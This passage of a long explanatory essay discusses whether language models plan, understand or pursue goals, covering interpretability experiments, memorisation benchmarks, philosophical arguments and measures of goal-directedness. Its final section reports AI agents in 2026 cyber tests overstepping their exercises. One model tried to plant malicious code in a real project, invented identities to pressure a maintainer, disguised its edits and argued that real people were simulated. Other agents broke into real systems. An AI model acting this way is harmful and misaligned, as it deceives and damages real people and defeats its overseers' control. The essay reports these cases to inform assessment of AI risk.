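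In every other model, including a Llama model with 70 billion weights, changing the values at the line break had almost no effect. These models kept using the last word of the first line. This weakens Maar and colleagues' steering results as evidence of planning, because they often changed the values at that word. If a model processes "ring" as though it were "light", its rhyme will change even if it doesn't plan the line and only uses that word when it reaches the end. The researchers' test with the missing word doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that the rhyme influences the rest of the line.

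Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if its representation of a later word causes it to produce that word and also shapes the words before it. They note that a program that prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on isn't planning, even though someone could predict its future output. They tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

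The largest model, with 14 billion weights, produced "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". When Hanna and Ameisen switched off the features for the planned word, models that had correctly chosen "an" became less likely to do so. Making these features five times stronger where a model had failed greatly improved its performance.

The same models did little planning in rhyming couplets. They usually wrote most of the second line before looking back for the rhyme. When the researchers changed features that represent the rhyme's sound, the larger models used a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did. The best evidence of planning was for short phrases, such as "in the night".

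These experiments suggest that some language models plan within the forward pass, and that this planning improves with model size and depends heavily on the task. They don't cover plans that a model writes out. Many current models write pages of readable working before they answer, in which they can list several approaches and choose one. This written working isn't always reliable. Lindsey and colleagues found a case in which, after a user suggested an answer to a maths problem, Claude chose an intermediate result that would lead to it.

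### Tests with unpublished and altered questions

Researchers can also test for memorisation without examining a network's internals, by asking it questions it can't have seen. In *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024) asked language models to carry out programs line by line. Models from the period of GPT-4 could follow short programs but made more mistakes with longer ones. When GPT-3.5 had to sort a long list by a particular method, it often skipped the steps and just wrote out the numbers in order, so its answer could be right even though it had not followed the procedure. It also did better with well-known sorting methods than with obscure ones, which suggests it was relying partly on memory.

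Later systems do much better on much harder problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) collects 50 unpublished calculations from researchers in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, and the answers are numbers or short expressions that are hard to guess. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and write and run programs, solved 49 of them for less than three dollars each on average.

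GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the problems without web access, although many of them depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the model has memorised large parts of the physics literature. But memorised formulas are not enough to solve these problems. One problem about black holes was based on a published calculation in five dimensions and required the result in four. GPT-6 Astra solved it, while two weaker models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, used the five-dimensional formulas without adapting them and got the wrong answer.

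The marking provided further evidence against copied answers. The researchers at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then rechecked their own solutions and found mistakes. A model that had seen those solutions would probably have repeated the mistakes. The evidence is still limited because some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems, which might have leaked the answers, and each model took the full test only once in each condition. The models also left part of the arithmetic to programs they wrote, so a clerk would have to work through those programs as well as the network.

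Easy questions can be just as informative if the test repeats them with small changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 136 groups of four similar questions, such as counting the mugs without steam rising from them in a picture. At least three out of four people had solved the original question in each group. The researchers then changed names, layout or other details to produce the other three. A model passes a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, so one mistake in 16 answers means failure.

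The table compares the results for four of the 18 models with the pass rate we would expect if each answer had the same independent chance of being right.

| Model | Right on a single try | Groups passed if mistakes were random | Groups actually passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 0.2% | 18.6% |

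The models pass more groups than they would if their mistakes were random, because they tend to make mistakes on the same questions. But a model that fails one question in a group usually answers the other three correctly every time. It seems to have a procedure that works for most versions of the task and fails on particular details.

Memorised answers explain only a small part of the model's wrong answers. In about 8% of them, the model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise instead of noticing the detail that had changed. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a riddle after the researchers had changed the condition that made that answer right. An AI judge counted roughly 440 such cases among nearly 59,000 answers. Misreading a picture accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

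Extra reasoning also made a large difference on some tasks. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 97.5% of the groups on mathematics and following rules with its reasoning effort set to high, and 55.1% with less reasoning. If the model were just retrieving stored answers, the extra steps would help little. On questions about pictures, more reasoning raised its score by only three points, because reasoning can't supply details that the model failed to pick out of the image.

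### The same numbers on paper

All these results apply to hand simulation, because a clerk who runs the same network writes down the same internal values. If the clerk ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on the couplet about the carrot, the numbers for the line break would contain the pattern for "rabbit", and a researcher could find it with the same calculations Lindsey and colleagues used on the computer. The researcher could also change the numbers so that the clerk, without knowing why, would go on to write a line ending in "habit".

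The clerk would need about 17,000 years to compute each token of Gemma-3-27B's output. In the couplets that Ma and Rui used, the rhyming word came on average eight tokens after the line break. The information that determines the rhyme would therefore be on the clerk's paper more than 100,000 years before the clerk wrote the rhyming word. A visitor during that time would see only someone multiplying numbers, but could still work out from the sheets how the line was likely to end.

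Ma and Rui's results are evidence against the objection that researchers read the plan into the numbers, as someone might read a chess game into a waterfall. Their probes are too simple to write poetry, and when they used the same kind of probe to predict words eight tokens ahead in ordinary text, it did no better than guessing from how common each word is. The information about the rhyme must therefore have been in the network's values. Replacing those values in Gemma-3-27B also changed the rhyme, which would not happen if the plan existed only in the researchers' interpretation.

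The claim that a paper process has no plans needs evidence about the particular network. It is true of the notebook model, which writes PLAN without comparing anything, but false of Leela's network on the puzzles where the network considers later moves, even if a person does every multiplication by hand. Likewise, if a Llama model doesn't choose its rhyme at the line break when it runs on a chip, it doesn't do so on paper. Whether such findings also justify talk of goals is a separate question.

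### Shared concepts and conscious understanding

In Searle's room, the English and Chinese answers come from two unrelated processes, but in language models the processes overlap. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the calculation was the same in all three languages, while separate features represented which language to answer in. When the researchers replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found using an English prompt, Claude gave a synonym in all three languages.

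This is good evidence that the network uses general concepts and not only the shapes of characters, so it supports the view that it understands in the sense of being competent. Searle could accept the experiment's results and still deny that the network understands in the demanding sense, because he would regard the shared features as more symbols.

Lindsey and colleagues also found features that distinguish questions Claude can answer from ones it can't. Changing these features could make Claude act as if it knew facts it didn't. The researchers call this a possible basis for a simple form of self-knowledge, but say it is unclear whether it reflects any deeper awareness. Claude might just be guessing from how familiar a name is. Claude also misdescribed how it added 36 and 59, which is a reason not to rely on its reports about itself. Its saying that it consciously understands a sum would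 be weak evidence that it does.

The experiments detect what information a network holds and how that information affects its output. How much this tells us about experience depends on what experience requires. A detailed map of the network would be highly relevant for someone who thinks the right organisation of information is enough, and it would be equally relevant to the clerk's paper. Even a complete map would not settle the question for someone who agrees with Searle that experience depends on the biology of the brain.

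## Whether "only arithmetic" rules out understanding and goals

A complete record of a network's calculations would contain only numbers and operations on numbers. *AI and World Models* (2026) states that inside a language model there are "no beliefs, feelings, consciousness or intelligence", and people often defend views like this by pointing out that the network only does arithmetic. This is a deflationary description, a low-level account of a system offered as a reason to deny it mental or impressive abilities. Nobody disputes that the network does arithmetic, but people disagree about whether that rules out understanding and goals.

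### The redescription fallacy

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) call it the "redescription fallacy" to argue that a system can't model some mental capacity simply because its operations can be explained in less abstract terms. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of neurons firing.

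The argument from "every step is arithmetic" to "the network can't understand" is invalid as it stands, because it also needs the premise that nothing made of arithmetic steps can understand. Millière and Buckner think critics need evidence that the kind of system they describe could never carry out the process in question. For some abilities, such as playing chess, a similar premise is false, since Turing's paper chess program worked by adding up points and beat a beginner.

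Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, calls the bare "only arithmetic" argument "too cheap". If a low-level description ruled out higher-level ones, computers wouldn't do arithmetic either, because they are only logic gates, and people wouldn't think, because brains are only chemicals.

Critics can repair the argument by naming something an ability requires and showing that networks can't have it. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks lack the structure to recombine familiar parts as human thought does. For example, someone who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean also knows what "jump twice" means. Millière and Buckner report that researchers later tested networks for this ability with SCAN, a set of commands that a network has to turn into series of actions. The researchers left some combinations out of the training data, and early networks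 did much worse on those. Many transformers have since got most or all of them right, some with changes to their design or training.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's fallback argument was that a network that succeeds at a task may just be carrying out rules for manipulating symbols. That would matter to a theory of how minds work, but the network would still be able to do the task.

Klein starts from a different premise, that people need a format with more structure than a list, such as a tree, to process language. In "The dog that chased the cats was tired", for example, the word "was" goes with "dog", although "cats" is nearer. Klein argues that the numbers a transformer passes from layer to layer support a list at best. If so, language models don't use language the way people do. But Klein accepts that they have learned to use it "via very different means", so the argument concerns only how they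 do so. It also covers only simple transformers, and Klein released it as an unfinished draft.

Theoretical work on consciousness can also supply the missing premise. Hoel (2025) argues in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* that language models are very close to other systems that would give the same outputs for the same inputs, and that no testable and non-trivial theory could count those systems as conscious. This argument is much more serious than "only arithmetic", but it gives no reason to doubt a model's abilities, because those systems would give the same answers.

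### Fragile behaviour and suspicious origins

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) begins with the example of a pen pal. If a pen pal of many years seemed to have a coherent view of the world, we would assume that they had a mind unless we found a reason not to. The paper examines two strategies for providing such a reason for language models.

The robustness strategy treats fragile behaviour as evidence against reasoning. If a student does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect that the student has memorised the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a reasoning problem but fails after a small change in wording, reasoning is no longer the best explanation of its success.

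Grzankowski and colleagues reply that a failure can have causes other than poor reasoning. For example, models have had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", possibly because they receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters.

People also make systematic mistakes. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many say two, although Noah took them, and nobody concludes from this that people can't reason. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and a surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died.

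These replies are good objections to drawing conclusions from isolated failures, but a widespread pattern of failure would still count against a model. Models differ in how much of that pattern they show, and Kelly and colleagues found a wide gap between strong and weak models in their tests. The robustness strategy is therefore a sensible way to judge a particular model but a poor argument against language models in general.

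The etiological strategy relies on how a model was trained or how it produces its outputs. According to some versions, mental states aren't needed to explain the outputs, because a model trained on human descriptions of feelings would write about feelings whether or not it had any. According to others, mental states can't explain the outputs. Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text expresses no intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

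According to Grzankowski and colleagues, explaining a model's behavior by its training makes an explanation in terms of mental states unnecessary only if the two compete and the training explanation is better. Often they don't compete. To predict the next word of "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a model has to solve a small problem in logic, so training it to predict text may teach it to reason. The training explanation is also uninformative, because "it predicts the next token" fits every output a model could give. If we suppose that a model can work out what other people believe, we can predict that it will pass new tests of that ability and then check whether it does.

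In response to Bender and colleagues, the paper argues that models may learn about their readers during later training, when people rate the models' answers. It is also hard to show that a network represents nothing about its reader.

Reports of feelings are different. The paper accepts that training on human descriptions of experience may fully explain why a model describes experiences, and that this explanation competes with the idea that the model has experiences.

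The paper concludes in favour of a position it calls modest inflationism. On this view, people may attribute knowledge, beliefs and desires to language models if they define these states in undemanding terms, but they should be much more cautious about consciousness. A belief, for example, might be defined as an internal state that represents something as true and guides behaviour in the usual way. One objection is that this makes the claim true by definition. The paper replies that states like these are real mental states, even if human beliefs usually involve more. Each attribution still needs evidence that the model has such a state.

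People readily talk about models as if they had minds, and the paper also treats this as some evidence that models do have them. This evidence seems weak, since people have talked the same way about far simpler programs.

### "Just predicting the next token" and "just math"

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) compare a model trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so that fact doesn't explain why one can name pitchers from the 1970s and the other can say how to whisk an egg. To explain the difference, we have to describe what each model has learned about how words and sentences relate to one another.

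The same paper raises the question of why people who call a model "just" a token predictor don't call it "just" a number cruncher. A natural answer is that training adjusted the numbers for the purpose of predicting tokens. By the same reasoning, most models also have the purpose of answering questions and following instructions, because developers train them further to do so.

Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its makers started improving it as a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but it is still a water displacer because its makers never redesigned the basic formula for lubrication. The paper likens language models to Play-Doh rather than WD-40. This comparison helps decide what to call a model, but a model developed to give advice might still give bad advice. The baseball example is more useful because it concerns what the models can do.

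Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, discuss a similar phrase in *Aren't AIs "just math"?*. They compare it to calling humans "just biochemistry", and note that humans still landed on the moon. Strictly, they write, an AI is a physical machine whose operations people can describe mathematically, and it affects the world if people read its outputs or connect them to robots. They add that the ones and zeros in an image file can encode a picture of flowers in sunlight, although the digits themselves are nothing like flowers.

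The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anna Karenina, a Book Like Any Other* makes the same point by dismissing Tolstoy's novel as ink on paper.

These comparisons show that being "just math" doesn't rule out understanding or goals, but they don't show that any particular AI is intelligent or dangerous. A puddle is also just chemistry, and a telephone directory is also just ink on paper. To learn what a system can do, we have to look at how its parts are organised and how it behaves.

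### When the mechanism should lower the estimate

Learning how a thing works is sometimes a good reason to think less of it. ELIZA, Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist, matched each sentence to a pattern and put some of the user's words into a stock reply. If someone typed "I am unhappy", it might ask, "How long have you been unhappy?" Anyone who knows this rule can predict that ELIZA might answer "I am five feet tall" with "How long have you been five feet tall?"

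Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin whose owner believed it could calculate. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and was usually right. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans couldn't do sums but was very good at reading people. The horse was watching the questioner, who made a tiny, involuntary movement when the taps reached the right number. As this explanation predicted, Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight.

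In both cases the explanation predicted failures that nobody would expect from a real listener or a real calculator. This suggests that, in general, a description of a mechanism counts against an ability when it predicts where performance will fail.

| Description of the mechanism | Failure it predicts |
|---|---|
| ELIZA puts the user's words into stock replies | Absurd replies when a sentence fits the pattern but not the conversation |
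| Hans taps until the questioner moves | Wrong answers when the questioner doesn't know the answer |
| A model has memorised the answers to a published test | Poor results on new questions of the same kind |
| GPT-3 reads "940" as one token but splits "941" into "9" and "41" | Uneven mistakes in arithmetic with longer numbers |
| A network only does arithmetic | None in particular |

Millière and Buckner's GPT-3 example shows that low-level facts can matter. The way a model splits up numbers is a good reason to doubt its long multiplication, though not its French. But every network does only arithmetic, whether or not it has been trained and whether it plays chess well or badly, so we can't use that fact to predict what any of them will do.

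Millière and Buckner propose starting from the assumption that a language model merely retrieves stored answers, like Block's lookup table, and then looking for evidence against it. Psychologists who study animals have long followed a similar rule, Morgan's Canon, preferring simple explanations such as reflexes until the evidence rules them out. This deflationary assumption is useful because it makes predictions that tests can refute. "Only arithmetic" can't serve as the starting assumption, since no behaviour could count against it.

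The test applies to abilities, which are only part of what people mean by a mind. If we found Block's complete table inside a machine, we would learn that the machine isn't thinking, but we wouldn't lower our estimate of what it can say. We also can't use the test to tell whether a system has experiences, unless we know what a system without them would fail to do.

### If every step has an explanation

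If a clerk kept every sheet from a hand simulation, we could trace each word of the answer back through the arithmetic to the weights and the prompt. No step would need a belief or a plan to explain it. Some people conclude that beliefs and plans explain nothing in a network, and that mental explanations of its calculations are therefore unnecessary.

*Deflating Deflationism* notes that a parallel argument applies to people. If neural activity is enough to make someone reach for a glass, wanting a drink seems to play no part in causing the action, unless the action has two sufficient causes. Many philosophers would rather accept two causes than deny that wanting a drink ever makes anyone reach for one. Fodor wrote that if such ordinary explanations were false, "it's the end of the world". Critics who dismiss a network's plans because every step has an explanation must therefore either dismiss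 human plans too or say why the cases differ.

A complete trace shows why the network produced "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, but not what it would have done with a different city. To find that out from the arithmetic alone, the clerk would have to start again. If we know that the network identifies the state and then finds its capital, we can predict its answers for hundreds of cities. This description captures something that many different traces have in common, without adding any cause beyond the arithmetic.

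This reply works for beliefs and plans because attributing them to a system helps predict what it does, but it works less well for experience. If a system would behave the same with or without feelings, attributing feelings to it would not improve any prediction, and people who believe it has them need another argument.

### Predicting a chess engine

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we use its materials and the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume it will work as designed, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing what is inside. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

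If a chess engine does ten billion operations to choose a move, a clerk doing one every ten seconds would take about 3,200 years to work out the same move by hand. But if the engine's opponent has left a queen where a pawn can safely take it, anyone who knows the rules can predict the engine's reply in seconds by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the queen.

The quick method is less exact. In a footnote to *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett estimates that in chess the intentional stance usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves. But it also predicts that a strong engine will beat a beginner whatever the beginner plays. The clerk would need a new calculation for every game the beginner might choose to establish that by arithmetic.

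*Real Patterns* explains why Dennett thinks such predictions track something real. Its example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows, each alternating ten black dots with ten white. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes and listing any dots that don't fit takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The pattern is gone once there are so many stray dots that listing them takes up as much space as describing the stripes saves.

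The chess engine's moves meet this criterion. A player often has about 30 legal moves, so recording which one was played takes 4.9 bits. If assuming that the engine wants to win narrows the choice to three, recording the move takes 1.6 bits. Over a 40-move game, that would shorten the record from 196 bits to 63, provided that the engine always chose one of the three. The reduction is the same whether the engine runs on a chip or on paper, since the moves are the same.

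Another passage from *True Believers*, quoted on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*, compares an Earthling with a Martian who charts the physical path of everything involved. The Earthling overhears someone promise to be home for dinner and predicts that a car will soon stop outside. The prediction comes true however much the route changes, which would look like a miracle to a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires. Someone who had read every sheet of the clerk's arithmetic but never thought of the engine as trying to win would be in the Martian's position.

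Dennett concludes that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that treating a chess program this way can be practical, but denies that a useful description is evidence of real beliefs or desires. Dennett thinks there is no further fact to find once the predictions succeed, and his critics think there is, but the program will play the same moves whoever is right. If the critics mean conscious desire, predicting those moves won't reveal it.

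People can also take up the intentional stance too easily. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) discusses a study that asked language models whether transcripts came from an evaluation. The models did better than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". *Lessons from a Chimp* objects that performing a task is not the same as being aware. Dennett's own standard supports some of this caution. Picking out test transcripts when asked doesn't show that a model considers the question unprompted, or behaves differently because of the answer. Researchers would have to test those predictions separately.

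### The thermostat

One objection to the intentional stance is that it works on almost anything. Dennett himself says a thermostat turns off the boiler when it comes to believe that the room is warm enough, and he quotes an electrician who told him lightning wants to find the best way to ground. Searle thought that any theory that attributes beliefs to thermostats fails to explain how minds differ from things like thermostats, which is what it was supposed to explain.

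The criterion from *Real Patterns* suggests an answer. Saying that a thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees" tells us no more than saying that it "turns the boiler off at 20 degrees", which is just as simple. But supposing that a chess engine wants to win predicts its moves much better than any rule of similar length. Talk of wants and beliefs is therefore most useful when it improves on the simple alternatives as well as on the full list of movements, and how far it does so is a matter of degree.

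If a goal is just an outcome that a system tends to bring about despite obstacles, a thermostat has one, because it runs the boiler for longer when someone opens a window. This doesn't imply that the thermostat has feelings. It also has no plans, since it can only respond to cold by running the boiler and doesn't compare courses of action.

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy warned against demanding a definition of belief that settles every imaginable case. He thought that concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. The lack of a sharp line between thermostats and chess engines is therefore a poor reason to stop applying the concept of belief to either.

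### Measuring belief and goal-directedness

Researchers have tried to replace such impressions with measurements. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many questions. In one of three settings, they gave models the medical details of 500 patients and asked about each patient's risk of kidney disease in 16 ways. In some prompts they asked for a probability, and in others they asked whether to test the patient or whether to take a bet that would win two points if the patient had the disease and lose one if not. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others.

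For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, which also tended to act only at a higher probability when the prompt described the action as a bet. The method covers only single decisions about yes-or-no questions. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all the results and still deny that the models believe anything. But the sceptic would have to agree that a model's answers are consistent with each other in the way we would expect if it had beliefs.

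Goals are harder to measure. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that if we know what an agent wants, we can infer what it believes from what it does. If a dog wants food but ignores a bag, it probably doesn't know there is food inside. We may know neither a language model's beliefs nor its goals, so different combinations of the two can explain the same behaviour.

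MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's idea into a formula. Imagine a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The researchers ask how much better we can predict its choices by supposing that it wants the cheese, with some allowance for mistakes, than by guessing at random. For one decision, the score is

average of ln(predicted probability of the chosen action) − ln(1 / number of options).

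If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that direction a probability of 0.8. The first part is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, and the second part is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its choices are just as far from random.

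A thermostat that always switches on and off correctly would also score 0.69 per decision. The formula compares a goal only with chance, not with a simple rule about temperature, so it doesn't answer the thermostat objection.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) raise other problems. If every direction leads into the same black hole, a mouse that wants to reach it behaves exactly like one that wanders at random. A mouse that reliably finds the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. With two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, and that a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system.

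Behaviour is never enough to identify one exact description of a goal, but researchers can rule out many descriptions by changing the situation, for example by replacing the cheese with bread. The remaining uncertainty is serious if the possible goals would lead to different behaviour in untested situations.

Another difficulty is that an agent may fail because it lacks skill, however hard it tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the tendency to use the abilities one has:

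goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

In one task, models had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring the blocks with an unreliable instrument. The researchers tested each skill separately to estimate how tall a model's towers would be if it made full use of its measuring skill. If random choices give towers averaging 15 centimetres, full use would give 17.5, and the model's actual towers average 16.5, its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.5 − 15) = 0.6.

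They ran these tests on eight models in March and April 2025. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Prompts that urged them to try harder helped only a little. Much more capable agents have appeared since, so the scores are out of date. The finding that models don't always use their full ability is still useful, because a model that does badly on a test may be able to do better.

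Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked inside a model as well. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, navigate to a goal square in grids with walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests it was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key every time. But in grids with a key and no door, it picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

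They then trained probes to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal values. The maps placed the model and the goal in roughly the right area but showed the walls poorly. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed map, so many of the model's mistakes may have come from a faulty map rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

This evidence is suggestive but incomplete. An inaccurate map will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered the internal values in every layer at once, so they haven't yet shown that the model uses the map their probes found.

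A clerk running GPT-OSS-20B by hand would get the same scores in these grids, including those with useless keys, because the grids don't change while the model is computing its next move.

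## What slowness should change in assessments of capability and risk

A network that breaks into computers would be almost harmless if simulated by hand. Unlike a grid puzzle, which stays the same while a clerk works on it, a company under attack can repair its software before the clerk works out the next move. The same network could still do harm on fast chips, unless it lacks an ability it would need to do harm at any speed. Saba names one such ability, the ability to tell what is true.

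### Saba's argument against dangerous AI

The computing magazine Communications of the ACM published Saba's argument on its blog. Saba asks whether an intelligent machine could be dangerous on its own, apart from accidents, misuse, and the kind of harm that comes from hurricanes, knives or believing everything a chatbot writes.

1. To cause harm, a system must devise a plan with harm as its goal.
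2. The plan must have subgoals.
3. Before starting on the next subgoal, the system must know that it has achieved the last one.
4. To know that, it must know what has become true.
5. A language model can't decide what is true, so it can't cause harm.

Saba defends the last step by saying that a language model learns statistical patterns from text and cannot decide which parts of the text are true. Saba also calls the model passive. That was a fair description of a chatbot that only answered questions, but an agent is a language model in a loop with other software. The model writes a command, the software runs it, and the result is added to the text for the next forward pass. If the model tries a password, the result shows whether the password worked.

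In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had agents search a simulated computer network for a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents went outside the exercise and took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions. They came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

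In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted the code for approval, and invented several identities to pressure one maintainer. When someone questioned the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

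These events contradict premise 1. AISI concluded that Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise and that the deception was a by-product. Its goal was to find the data, and the maintainers were an obstacle. Premise 2 fits the case well, because the attack took several steps in a particular order.

Premise 3 is too strong as a general rule, because a swindler can send a thousand letters without knowing whether anyone has read them. But this attack did need feedback, and Mythos 5 could use it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran similar exercises on a simulated internet in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* and read the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. In one run, Mythos 5 found that the network blocked outgoing email and that a test for human users stopped it from opening an account on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It wrote "Email path fully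 dead" and concluded that its plan could work only if the project happened to release a new version. Whether or not this counts as knowing, Mythos 5 kept track of the failed steps accurately enough to choose the next one.

Saba has a better case on another question of truth, because Mythos 5 was bad at judging whether the people it targeted were real. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model rated it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real" but still treated the developers as part of the test.

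To find out whether better evidence would have stopped the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed it without internet access. A long run exceeds the amount of text a model can read at once, so the agent's software periodically replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added facts suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when they let it continue the task, it attacked every time, even after 16 additions. They then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

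Mythos 5's reasons were often poor. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think that training which rewards finished tasks may be the cause, though they had no access to the details of that training. They also relied on what the models wrote about themselves, which can be misleading, as Claude's description of how it added 36 and 59 was.

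Premise 5 is therefore partly right about Mythos 5, but it doesn't support Saba's conclusion. A model that couldn't tell whether any step had worked would probably fail at long attacks. Mythos 5 could tell which steps had failed. Its errors about who was real removed a reason to stop, and that kind of poor judgement makes an agent more dangerous.

A defender of Saba could reply that Mythos 5 had no intentions of its own and only imitated a hacker. Crooked Timber's *Half-Baked Thoughts On Whether We Should Fear AI* (2023) considers the same objection, that a language model is "just a statistics-based mimic", and replies that "agent is as agent does". The maintainer had to deal with the malicious code whether or not Mythos 5 had intentions.

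Other tests in 2026 did affect real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes an exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to attack an invented company. It couldn't reach the target, found a real website with the same name, and broke into that instead. In another test, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository where programmers get Python software, believing this was part of a simulation. These cases refute the claim that language models can never be harmful on their own. The harm was far smaller than the destruction of humanity, which was Saba's main subject, and the cases don't show how likely that is.

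### The same weights on paper and on chips

If one person replaced each chip, every calculation would take about 10^16 times longer. How much that matters depends on the task.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that, under the equations that describe how fluids move, a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. Mathematicians had wondered about this for roughly 90 years. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the agents needed about 88 hours, and that putting the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17.

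Simulating those 88 hours by hand would take about 100 trillion years, more than 7,000 times the age of the universe. If every agent slowed down equally, their messages would still arrive in the same order, and the agents would write the same proof, which Lean would still accept.

A correct description of a software flaw stays correct, as a proof of a theorem does, but people value the description because they run the software. In October 2026, two critical flaws became known in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They let attackers run their own code on a server without a password. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, AI found the flaws before attackers did. If the search took an hour on chips, the clerks would need more than a trillion years to finish it. Their description of the flaws would be correct, but people would have stopped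 using that version of PHP long before the clerks finished.

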